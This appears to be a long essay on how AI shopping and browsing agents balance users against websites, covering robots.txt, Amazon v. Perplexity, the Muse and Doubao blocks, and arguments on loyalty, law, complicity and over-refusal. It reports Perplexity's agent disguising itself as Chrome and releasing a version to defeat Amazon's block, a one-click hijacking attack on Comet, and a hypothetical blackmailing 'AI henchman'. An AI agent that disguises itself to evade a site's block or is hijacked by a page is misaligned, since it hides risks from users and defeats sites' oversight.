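The assistant can reasonably open the motorway article even if the newspaper's robots.txt disallows the assistant by name, because the woman chose the page and is free to read it. A single visit puts no strain on the server, and if the assistant uses its real name, the newspaper can still block the next one. When she asks an open question, the assistant should follow robots.txt, because other sources will usually serve her equally well and the newspaper is more likely to lose a visit from her. In either case, a prominent link to whatever the assistant has read gives the publisher some chance of a reader.

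If a site blocks the assistant from reading an article, the assistant should stop and tell the user. The user can open the article and paste in the text, which takes half a minute and gives the publisher its visit. The assistant shouldn't disguise itself to get past the block, or piece together an answer from other sites without saying so. Cloudflare found that when a block succeeded, Perplexity drew on other sites instead, and its answers became vaguer. A user who doesn't know about the block will mistake such an answer for a summary of the article.

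Anthropic's stricter rule makes Claude-User obey robots.txt even when the user has supplied the link. This is better for publishers, and most users lose only the half-minute it takes to find and copy the text themselves. The rule is a greater burden on people who can't see the screen well enough to do that. Robots.txt can't make an exception for them, because its rules apply to programs and not to the people using them.

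## Shopping agents and platform terms: Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent usually has to buy things through the user's account with the shop, which holds the user's delivery address, payment card and order history. The user can use the account only under the shop's terms, which may exclude agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over purchases made this way. The case led to the first US appeals court ruling on whether an agent that shops for a user breaks the law against hacking.

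### How Comet places an order

Perplexity's shopping agent is part of its web browser, Comet. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) divides Comet into three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an optional Assistant that can click and type in that browser, and the AI on Perplexity's servers that decides what to click. EFF, Mozilla and others filed the brief to support Perplexity, but the judges singled out its description of the system as the clearest they had.

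Suppose a user asks the Assistant to buy a pair of boots on Amazon for less than $100:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's request.
3. The servers choose the next step, such as typing "boots" in the search box, and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

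This repeats until the Assistant has ordered the boots. According to this description, every request to Amazon comes from the user's own computer, not from Perplexity's servers.

The user's password stays on that computer too. When the user logs in, Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer, and the browser returns it with each later request. But a screenshot can contain anything Amazon displays to a logged-in customer, so Perplexity may receive the user's address or past orders if the Assistant opens a page that shows them.

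### Amazon's complaints

Amazon's lawyer set out the company's objections in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive a few days before the lawsuit. The objections differ in kind, and some are much better than others.

Amazon says that Comet breaks its Conditions of Use. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* reports that these require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. So an agent that identified itself would still be in breach as soon as it entered a customer's account. In a public statement, Amazon defends its position by comparing agents with food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. However, several delivery apps listed restaurants without asking, until California and other states required the restaurant's agreement. The comparison is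 a reasonable argument for a similar law on shopping agents, but it doesn't show that shops already have a right to refuse them.

Amazon also objects to how Comet concealed itself. A browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a line of text that names the browser. Comet's string identified it as Google Chrome. According to Kaba, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got past the block.

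The companies had clashed before, in November 2024, when Perplexity was ordering goods for its customers through a few of its own Amazon accounts. This could make returns difficult for those customers. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had reached terms.

On data security, the letter points out that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them. McSherry and colleagues reply that Comet never sends passwords to Perplexity. Both statements can be true, since a company's terms often permit more than its product does. A more serious worry is that a malicious page or link can take control of the Assistant. Kaba cites an attack in which one click made Comet steal the user's data. Amazon has a fair interest in this, because a customer whose account is emptied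 by a thief will probably contact Amazon. But the customer bears most of the risk, and other shops' pages could carry such an attack just as easily.

Amazon also objects that it has to remove the agent's page views before billing advertisers, who pay to reach people. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes the complaint on the engineering work this takes. Perplexity told the court that Amazon's real concern was advertising, according to Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Perplexity may well be right, since an agent looking for cheap boots has little reason to look at a sponsored pair, and Amazon can't sell that agent's attention. Labelling the agent would make billing easier, but the shopper still wouldn't see the advertisements.

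Amazon also argues that Comet makes shopping worse. For example, the Assistant doesn't offer to add the boots to a delivery that is already on its way to the customer. This is a strange reason to exclude an agent the customer chose, although the customer may not realise what the agent missed.

### Permission from the user but not from Amazon

Amazon based its request for an injunction on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. A company can sue if such access costs it at least $5,000 in a year, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the same provision.

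On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction. She thought the question was close, but found that Amazon would probably win because it had refused permission and the user's permission was not enough. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and to delete the customer data they had collected there.

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social networks together on one page. In 2008, with its members' permission, it used their accounts to send promotional messages to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, and Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving the letter. The judges compared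 this to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. Once the bank has banned this person from the building, the friend's permission to open the box doesn't entitle them to go back in.

Perplexity's position looks much the same. It too had its users' permission, had received a letter telling it to stop, and had got around a block. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless put Chesney's order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). At the hearing in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying an old computer-fraud law to AI (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

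### Who enters Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026 the three judges lifted the injunction. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity did not need Amazon's authorisation under the CFAA. They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the user's permission.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity did not enter Amazon's merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, because only the browser exchanged data with Amazon. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions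 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and the person using it was the customer.

The remark about tools does not settle the case on its own, because a burglar who sends a robot through a window has still broken in, and the definition of "whoever" that the judges quoted includes companies. The result therefore depends on their view that the customer, and not Perplexity, was using the Assistant. There is a good case for that view, since the customer opens the browser, picks the shop, asks for the boots and can stop the purchase at any moment. But the customer may type only one sentence, after which Perplexity's AI makes dozens of choices, including which boots to buy. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges accepted that the answer might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or that its maker controlled more closely.

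The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* in two ways. First, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes, the court in that case had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed, with little analysis, that Power itself had accessed Facebook. Second, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a member's computer. The judges also considered a case at the other extreme, in which a browser extension had only collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. They admitted that Comet's Assistant does more than that.

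So a good deal depends on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser in a data centre and logged in from there, Amazon would receive the same order and the customer would get the same boots, but *Power Ventures* would probably apply. The location does matter a little, because people can watch a browser on their own screen and close it, and their passwords can stay on their own device. But someone who wants an agent to watch for a price cut overnight, with the laptop shut, needs a browser that runs elsewhere, and it would be odd to treat the purchase as a kind of hacking for that reason.

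The statute's criminal penalties gave the judges a better reason for caution. Courts are supposed to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers illegally, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser.

The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they thought customers who got a poor deal would blame the Assistant, which those customers had chosen. They also found that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

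### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling covers one federal statute and its Californian counterpart. In it, the judges only predicted who is likely to win, based on the evidence so far. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with its customers.

The footnote may matter more than the ruling. Ropes & Gray cite the example of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 hiQ won a CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit. Later that year the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

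Amazon may also have contract claims against Perplexity, particularly if it can prove the November 2024 agreement. It could argue that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break their contracts with Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor also mentions section 1201, the ban on circumventing digital locks. That claim would depend on whether a court saw Amazon's August 2025 block as a lock on copyrighted work. A New York judge was willing to see Google's test for human visitors that way.

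Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore the injunction, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling assumes that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so if Amazon proves that they do, *Power Ventures* may apply after all.

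The ruling is awkward for customers. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal position Perplexity's users are in if they are the ones who access Amazon. They are probably safe from the CFAA. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed into part of a computer system doesn't violate the statute by using it for an improper purpose, and customers are allowed into their own accounts. But they have accepted Amazon's terms, however much or little moral weight ticking a box carries. Amazon is unlikely to sue customers for shopping through an agent, but it could close their accounts, which may also hold e-books, films and years of photographs.

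### Blocking Muse and Doubao

Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, after Meta declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

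Amazon relied on its own terms against Muse, Meta's shopping agent, because it had no other option. Its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) had just failed, and *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that robots.txt was useless because Muse had no name to list in the file. Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents are reportedly next to be blocked (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

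These blocks now affect a lot of people. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Presumably fewer people shop with it. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can also buy things through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them from its more expensive plans to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

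App makers in China reacted similarly to an assistant built into a phone. In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. Like Comet's Assistant, Doubao read the screen and tapped through other companies' services on the user's own device. Within days, users reported that WeChat, the country's main messaging app, was logging them out. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

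ByteDance gave way, whereas Perplexity had released a new version, probably in part because ByteDance's users had more to lose. A shopper shut out of Amazon can buy boots elsewhere, but a person in China who loses WeChat may lose touch with colleagues and family and be unable to pay for lunch. The apps acted as they did even though both the phone's owner and its manufacturer had agreed to the assistant. Platforms that people can't do without have little need to go to court to keep agents out.

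### Warning the customer

The August ruling gives an agent's designer a strong reason to warn users about a shop's terms. If the customer is the one who enters the shop, the customer bears the consequences, while the company that makes the agent gains from every purchase. That company also has a reason not to warn them, since some people will stop using the agent when they hear that they could lose an account by using it.

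A warning in the agent's own terms of use would not be adequate, because hardly anyone would read it and shops' rules differ. The agent should warn the user the first time they send it to a shop that bars agents, before it enters the account. It should explain what the shop might actually do, then offer to find the boots and let the user place the order. If the user still wants the agent to continue, it can, which is also consistent with the guidance on warnings in OpenAI's revised Model Spec.

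The agent shouldn't mention every term it finds. Many small shops have a standard clause against "robots" that they copied and have never enforced. If the agent warned users about each one, they would soon approve the warnings without reading them, as Sony BMG's customers did with its licence. The provider could record which large shops enforce their terms by closing accounts or cancelling orders, so that the agent warns users when there is a real risk.

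When a shop's own notice, such as Amazon's, appears during a background task, the agent should stop and pass it on to the customer, because the agent may be the only one to read it. The notice has no authority over the agent, but it is addressed to the customer and concerns the customer's account. An agent that dismissed it and went on shopping would be hiding the risk from the customer.

### Being honest with a shop without obeying it

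The judges did not decide whether an agent should identify itself. Comet's identifying itself to websites as Chrome shows little intent to deceive on its own. Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome, and several other browsers built on that code identify themselves in nearly or exactly the same way. Perplexity's refusal to identify the agent when Amazon asked, and its later change to the software to defeat Amazon's block, are much harder to excuse.

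It is consistent to let an agent ignore a shop's terms but forbid it to lie to the shop, because a shop that knows the agent's real name can enforce the terms itself by refusing the order. To do so, the shop has to decide that keeping the agent out is worth losing the sale, showing its customers a refusal and dealing with their complaints. An agent that obeyed the terms of its own accord would spare the shop all of this. It would also enforce clauses that the shop had forgotten about or that a court might strike down. Such an agent would never have compiled the daily digest of eBay watches, which was useful for weeks before eBay cared enough to block Muse.

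When an agent disguises itself, the shop can't decide whether to admit it. The disguise also harms customers who have nothing to do with the agent. A shop that can't identify agents by name has to look for suspicious behaviour, and it will sometimes put a customer who types quickly or uses unusual software through extra checks. Most users won't know their agent is disguised, as with the pages Perplexity fetched in disguise, but here their own accounts are at risk.

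A serious objection is that if Amazon blocks every agent that identifies itself, an honest agent can't shop there, and the customer is no better off than with one that obeys Amazon. McSherry and colleagues argue that giving website owners power over people's browsing tools would damage competition, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant to protect. Schoen had the same fear about banks and attestation twenty years earlier.

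The objection is right that honesty can have serious drawbacks, but disguising the agent is a poor remedy. Customers who know that Amazon has refused their agent can place the order themselves in a few minutes or buy the boots from a shop that admits agents. An open refusal also gives competition authorities something to investigate. A disguise works only until the shop finds a way to detect it. After that, the agent's developer has to keep releasing new versions to get around new blocks, and customers can't tell from week to week whether their orders will go through.

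The duty should also be narrow. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, don't announce themselves to websites, since a shop has no need to know which of its customers are blind. An assistant can likewise explain a page the user has already opened without announcing itself. The shop's interest begins when the agent acts by itself, for example by placing orders, sending messages to sellers or changing the account. The label then only needs to name the agent and its provider. It can leave out the user's instructions, and it certainly shouldn't reveal that the user was willing to pay $100.

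## Arguments for the user's side and for the outsider's side

An agent that identifies itself truthfully to a shop but ignores the shop's ban on agents puts its user ahead of the shop. People who think this is right usually appeal to loyalty, or worry about machines that apply every rule without discretion. Their opponents appeal to the law, the assistant's share of responsibility for any wrong, the outsider's absence from the conversation, and the terms the user accepted. When these arguments conflict, as they often do, it helps to estimate how much harm a mistake would do on each side.

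### Loyalty

The argument from loyalty has three premises:

1. The user asks the assistant to act for them and under their direction.
2. Anyone who accepts such a role must put that person's interests first in matters connected with it.
3. An assistant that enforces an outsider's restriction puts the outsider's interests first.

If all three are true, the assistant should not enforce restrictions against its user.

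American law has long required human agents, such as stockbrokers, to be loyal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal, the person the agent works for. The agent may not pass on the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes, or accept a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work. So someone the farmer hired to get the tractor repaired could not report the farmer to the manufacturer, and a personal shopper could not take a secret commission from a boot shop.

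A principal can waive these duties, but only after the agent discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the decision. A lyrics app that secretly flagged its users to a record company would not meet this condition.

Agents owe outsiders something, though much less than they owe the people they serve. Jury instructions from the Colorado Judicial Branch cite a 2016 case about lawyers who write wills. The court declined to make the lawyers liable to people who had hoped to inherit, except for fraud or a malicious or tortious act, which includes negligent misrepresentation. So a lawyer can serve only the client and still have a duty not to deceive other people.

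The main objection is that an AI assistant is not an agent in this legal sense. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues doubt that an assistant's loyalty can be undivided, because its training, the provider's policies and the developer's instructions all shape what it does.

But human agents have conflicts of interest too, and the law responds by imposing duties on them. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes doing the same for companies that train or offer AI agents by making them fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests before their own. The duty would cover the task the user has delegated and rule out undisclosed conflicts of interest. Erickson (2026) argues for similar duties for conversational assistants because people confide in them about their health and money. The news site Forkast reports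 that Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026 with fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks would decide case by case, based on how a company markets and designs its AI, how the AI presents itself and how much users rely on it. This seems sensible, because a company that sells a "personal shopper" invites more trust than one that adds an AI summary to a search page.

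Some scholars would extend the duty to outsiders. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a proposal for AI systems that owe duties to many parties, perhaps including the general public, and balance those duties. This may suit an AI that works for a government. An assistant that had to balance the farmer's interests against the manufacturer's would be more like a judge than an agent, but would have to decide after hearing only one side.

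Loyalty gives an assistant a strong reason not to work against the user, but a much weaker reason to accept every request. A broker can turn down a client, and an agent who has accepted a job can normally give it up by telling the principal. So loyalty rules out reporting the farmer, but the assistant can still refuse to write a program that defeats the lock.

### Users before authors

Web standards apply a similar idea to software. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2025) ranks users' needs above those of people who write web pages, and both above those of browser makers. EFF likewise thinks device owners should decide who repairs their devices and which ink goes in their printers.

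The technologist Robin Berjon's paper *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* develops the idea, and the writer Cory Doctorow summarises it in Pluralistic's *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"* (2024). A browser that refuses to open a page because the connection is insecure can still be loyal, since its user also wants protection. Doctorow contrasts a clumsy agent, which fails its user by mistake, with a faithless one, which is designed to serve another party. A lyrics filter is clumsy when it blocks a nineteenth-century poem. When it blocks a new song, it works as intended, largely for the benefit of publishers and the provider, so by this standard it is at least partly faithless, even if there is a good reason to block the song.

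Doctorow thinks a loyal agent should warn its user of danger but let the user override the warning. Security specialists object that criminals can trick people into overriding it, as Schoen found with the owner override for trusted computing. Doctorow replies that extra checks eventually stop helping. A fraudster goes through a bank's checks several times a day and learns to pass them, while an honest customer who needs a lot of cash in an emergency faces them for the first time.

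W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft that the organisation has not endorsed, counts generative AI systems as user agents if they summarise websites or act on them for a user. Under the draft, such software must put its user's interests above those of its maker or anyone else. But the draft lets a user agent help its user make a commitment to a page in return for a service, and then keep that commitment. A program that deletes a rented film after two days can therefore be loyal to its user, provided the user really agreed to those terms.

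One reason to put users first is that companies and others often use technology to assert power over them, as Nottingham warns in *The Internet is for End Users*, a statement the Internet Architecture Board published in 2020. Another is that users far outnumber authors, so a small benefit to each user can outweigh a larger loss to each author. This second reason fails when one author would lose a great deal and each user would gain very little.

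The ranking also gives less support to users against other individuals. Nottingham's "end users" include people who are not using the system at all, such as a person in a photograph. If a man asks an assistant to identify a stranger from a picture, both are end users, and Nottingham advises minimising the harm in such conflicts. W3C cautions that its ranking "isn't absolute". These principles were also written for people who write technical standards, which affect everyone, rather than to settle a single request.

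### The law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should be loyal only within the law. They start from agency law, under which an agent has to obey only lawful instructions and is personally liable for unlawful acts. They add that human agents often refuse illegal orders because they respect the law or fear prison, and that AI agents will not reliably have either motive. They conclude that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders.

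They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman", and give the example of one that blackmails a 16-year-old cryptocurrency investor for $90,000. Such an agent would obey the law only when breaking it was likely to do its user more harm than good. Since some customers would prefer a henchman, competition alone might not get rid of such agents.

This argument is convincing for blackmail but gives little support to a shop's ban on agents. O'Keefe and colleagues count a breach of contract as a violation of law, and they note that the agent in their blackmail example breaks the chat service's terms. But they consider the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law much more important than niche areas, and they are most confident about agents that exercise government power. In the discussion under an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe denied that AI should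 follow all laws.

Their case for obeying the law also depends on legitimacy. In a democracy, elected representatives make the laws, which gives those laws more authority than a technology company's moral views. A shop, by contrast, writes its own terms. A legislature or court has made contracts binding, but the usual remedy for breaking one is to pay for the loss, and a shop that sells a pair of boots at full price through an agent has probably lost very little.

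A better objection is that the law sometimes protects the restriction in dispute. Section 1201 can forbid a farmer from bypassing a tractor's lock, even for a lawful repair. An assistant that obeyed every statute might then enforce the manufacturer's restriction against the farmer. Supporters can reply that the remedy is to change the statute, and that an assistant shouldn't replace Congress's judgement with its provider's.

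That reply works when the statute is clear, but someone has to decide how the assistant should interpret an unclear one. Lawfare raises the questions of whether a law-following AI should follow a law's text or its purpose, and how it should handle rules that divide benefits between consumers and corporations. Section 1201 raises both problems. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict what a court would decide, but two appeals courts disagree about whether the section covers locks on devices. O'Keefe and colleagues are also open to letting an agent take some legal risk.

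An agent that avoided everything a court might conceivably forbid would adopt the strictest reading of every law, which would favour whoever can afford to make aggressive legal claims. When the law is uncertain and the outsider would mainly lose control over repairs, it is better to explain the risk to the farmer than to treat the strictest reading as settled.

### Complicity

An assistant can have a moral reason to decline a request even when no law applies. Someone who knowingly helps another person do wrong shares some of the responsibility. An assistant often learns what its user intends, so if it helps with something wrong, its provider shares the responsibility, whether or not it makes sense to blame the assistant itself.

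A helper's responsibility for a wrong depends on how serious the wrong is, how much the helper knows and how closely the help is tied to it. A taxi driver who unknowingly takes a burglar to a house is innocent, but one who knows about the burglary and agrees to wait outside with the engine running shares the blame. An assistant that explains how copyright in translations works contributes little to a pirate publisher's later infringement. It contributes far more if it translates a new novel for someone who has announced a plan to sell the result without permission, because it produces the text that will be sold.

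Users often object that they could get the same help elsewhere. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a version of this problem in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and probably make faster progress. If only the outcome matters, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning neglected the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves.

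In 1975, another philosopher, Jonathan Glover, described a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. At first, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans, and each plainly does harm. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet they all still go hungry. A provider that reads local newspapers for millions of people could likewise say that no single answer affects the reporter's job.

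A refusal does less good when the user can get the same help elsewhere, but that doesn't excuse the helper. Whether help is available elsewhere also depends on what other providers do. If each one helps a pirate publisher because the others would, the help is available everywhere only because they all reasoned this way.

Complicity is still a poor reason to enforce a shop's terms. If a customer does only a slight wrong by sending an agent to a shop that bans agents, the agent's share of that wrong is also slight. An assistant can avoid complicity by declining, without blocking or reporting anyone. If it enforces an unfair restriction, it becomes complicit in the unfairness. If Deere did monopolise repairs, as the Federal Trade Commission alleged, an assistant that disabled a farmer's diagnostic program for Deere's benefit would have been helping a monopolist.

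### Absence

The outsider can't respond to what the user tells the assistant, so a decision that affects them is more likely to overlook their interests. The assistant may be the only participant able to raise those interests, so it should speak or act for the outsider.

American judges sometimes hear only one side of a case, for example when a person needs an urgent order against a violent partner. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the lawyer must then tell the judge all the material facts, including those that hurt the client's case, but still represents the client. By analogy, an assistant might tell the buyer that the shop bans agents, or remind someone who wants to post a group photograph that the others in it may object, without having to take the absent party's side.

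The obvious reply is that many outsiders are absent only from the conversation. Music publishers negotiated the rules for Claude's lyrics filter in court, where no user was present. Device makers lobby the Copyright Office against exemptions, and Amazon can block an agent as soon as it recognises one. These companies had chances to protect themselves before the user's request and will have more afterwards. If the assistant gives their interests extra weight because they are absent, it counts those interests twice.

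This reply doesn't work for people without such resources. A woman whose former partner wants help finding her new address can't block the question, and by the time she could go to court it may be too late. A songwriter who works alone has some recourse. Since 2022 the US Copyright Claims Board has heard claims for up to $30,000 without the expense of a federal lawsuit, but the person accused can opt out.

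An assistant should give an outsider's absence the most weight when the outsider could suffer serious harm and has no other protection. It should refuse to find a woman's address for her former partner, even if the partner gives a plausible reason. It has much less need to defend Amazon's interests. It may also guess wrong about what an absent person wants.

### Consent to terms nobody reads

A shop can also argue that its own customers agreed to its terms when they ticked the box. People should generally do what they have agreed to do, so the assistant should help the customer keep that agreement. If this is right, an agent that obeys the shop's ban is loyal to its user in the way that W3C allows, because it keeps the user's own commitment.

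But hardly anyone reads the terms. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software shops. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much.

In *Boilerplate* (2013), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued that calling this consent makes the word meaningless. She also objected that companies use standard terms to take away rights that legislatures gave people, such as the right to go to court, so one firm's lawyers can undo a public decision for millions of customers. The Norwegian judges who acquitted Jon Johansen made much the same complaint about notices on DVD covers.

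Under W3C's test for web permissions, designers may need to reconsider a feature if they can't explain to a typical user what the user is agreeing to, and the user must be able to refuse effectively. Sony BMG's licence failed this test because it never mentioned the rootkit. A shop's ban on agents is easy to explain, but a shopper who rejects it usually has to give up the whole account.

Radin's critics think people get something in return for accepting terms they don't read. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at Chicago, argued in a 2014 review that standard terms can lower prices, and that customers might be worse off if regulators removed the terms and companies charged more. In an older defence, Karl Llewellyn suggested in 1960 that customers agree to the few terms they discuss and give blanket assent to the rest, as long as these are not unreasonable or indecent.

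Llewellyn's idea is a good guide to what an ordinary customer owes. A customer who has never read a shop's terms still expects to pay, to give a real address and not to return worn boots as new. But a customer who opened an account in 2015, when nobody had an agent of this kind, would not have expected a ban on them. An email announcing the ban would be weak evidence that the customer agreed to it.

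A shop's rule has more moral weight once the customer knows about it. If a café has a sign saying that customers may not bring their own food, people who see it and sit down should normally comply, even though they never negotiated with the owner, because it is the owner's café. The comparison is weaker when a shop's website is the only place to buy something, or when the customer would lose photographs and e-books along with the account. But after Amazon's notice about Muse, or a clear warning from the agent, customers at least know what they are choosing, which they did not when the rule was only in terms they hadn't read.

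### When machines apply every rule

Legislators and companies write rules knowing that people will not always follow them. They rely on police officers, shopkeepers and judges to ignore harmless violations. If a machine applies the same rule every time, the rule becomes stricter than intended, even though its wording has not changed.

In *Code: Version 2.0* (2006), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig compares a speed limit, which threatens drivers with a fine, to a speed bump, which slows them down whether or not a police officer is watching. People design everything about software, so they can fill it with constraints that work like speed bumps. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Lessig worried such control would be too restrictive in copyright.

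Jonathan Zittrain, another legal scholar, warned in 2008 that products connected to their makers would make enforcement nearly perfect. In one of his examples, a Texas court found that EchoStar's television recorders infringed TiVo's patents, and in 2006 it ordered EchoStar to disable recording in most of the machines customers already had at home. An appeals court suspended the order.

People dislike automated enforcement even when they approve of the rule. Lawfare gives the example of traffic laws, citing a camera that Zurich scrapped after it had produced millions in fines. It also cites research on automatically checking whether websites comply with European privacy law. These checks could help enforce provisions that regulators rarely apply.

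Breaking a rule can also help improve it. Millions of people recorded television programmes at home before the Supreme Court decided in the Betamax case that this was fair use. If the first video recorders had been built to block protected films, the court might never have had to decide. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for the law to develop, but they also worry that one judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every AI agent at once. The trial judge's order against Perplexity, which an appeals court lifted five months later, shows how this could happen.

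The best reply is that machines also make it easier to break rules. Copyright owners have long ignored much minor infringement, such as a fan copying out a song, partly because copying by hand is slow. An assistant could produce ten thousand songs in an afternoon. An outsider who tolerated the fan never agreed to tolerate copying on that scale, so some automatic restraint may simply restore the earlier balance.

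This is a good reason to limit volume, but it doesn't require an assistant to apply every rule to every request. An agent can compile a daily digest of watches listed on eBay for one person without copying the whole catalogue every minute. A provider can let its assistant quote a few lines of many songs and still stop a user who keeps asking for the next few lines of the same song. Such limits restrict what automation has made easy and leave ordinary users some of the leeway they had before.

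### The cost of a mistake

A provider can't judge each request perfectly, so any policy will make mistakes. Suppose it has to choose whether its assistant should grant or refuse all requests of a certain kind. Let *p* be the share of these requests that are wrongful, *h* the harm that each wrongful one does, *c* the share of that harm that refusal prevents, and *b* the benefit of each lawful request. Refusal does more good than harm when

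p × h × c > (1 − p) × b

The left side is the harm that an average refusal prevents, and the right side is the benefit it blocks. The table applies this to two kinds of request, using invented figures.

| | 1,000 repair requests | 1,000 requests for a new novel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful share (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Harm of each wrongful request (*h*) | $500 | $15 |
| Share of harm that refusal prevents (*c*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
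| Benefit of each lawful request (*b*) | $200 | $5 |
| Harm prevented by refusing them all | $7,500 | $4,050 |
| Benefit lost by refusing them all | $190,000 | $500 |

Fifty of the repair requests are wrongful and would do $25,000 of harm in total. Refusing all the repair requests would prevent only $7,500 of this, because most of those users would find another way, and it would cost the 950 people with lawful repairs $200 each. For the novel, 900 people want a copy they have no right to, and only 100 have a good reason to ask, such as an author who has lost the manuscript. The assistant should help with the repairs and refuse to print the novel.

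The result for repairs would hold even if refusal prevented all the harm, because that would save only $25,000. With the other figures unchanged, refusal would pay only if each wrongful request caused more than about $12,700 of harm. Some requests could cause that much. For example, if one in twenty requests for help with a new car key came from a thief who would steal a $20,000 car, refusal would save $300,000 and cost $190,000. Honest owners would also lose less than $200 each if a registered locksmith could help them.

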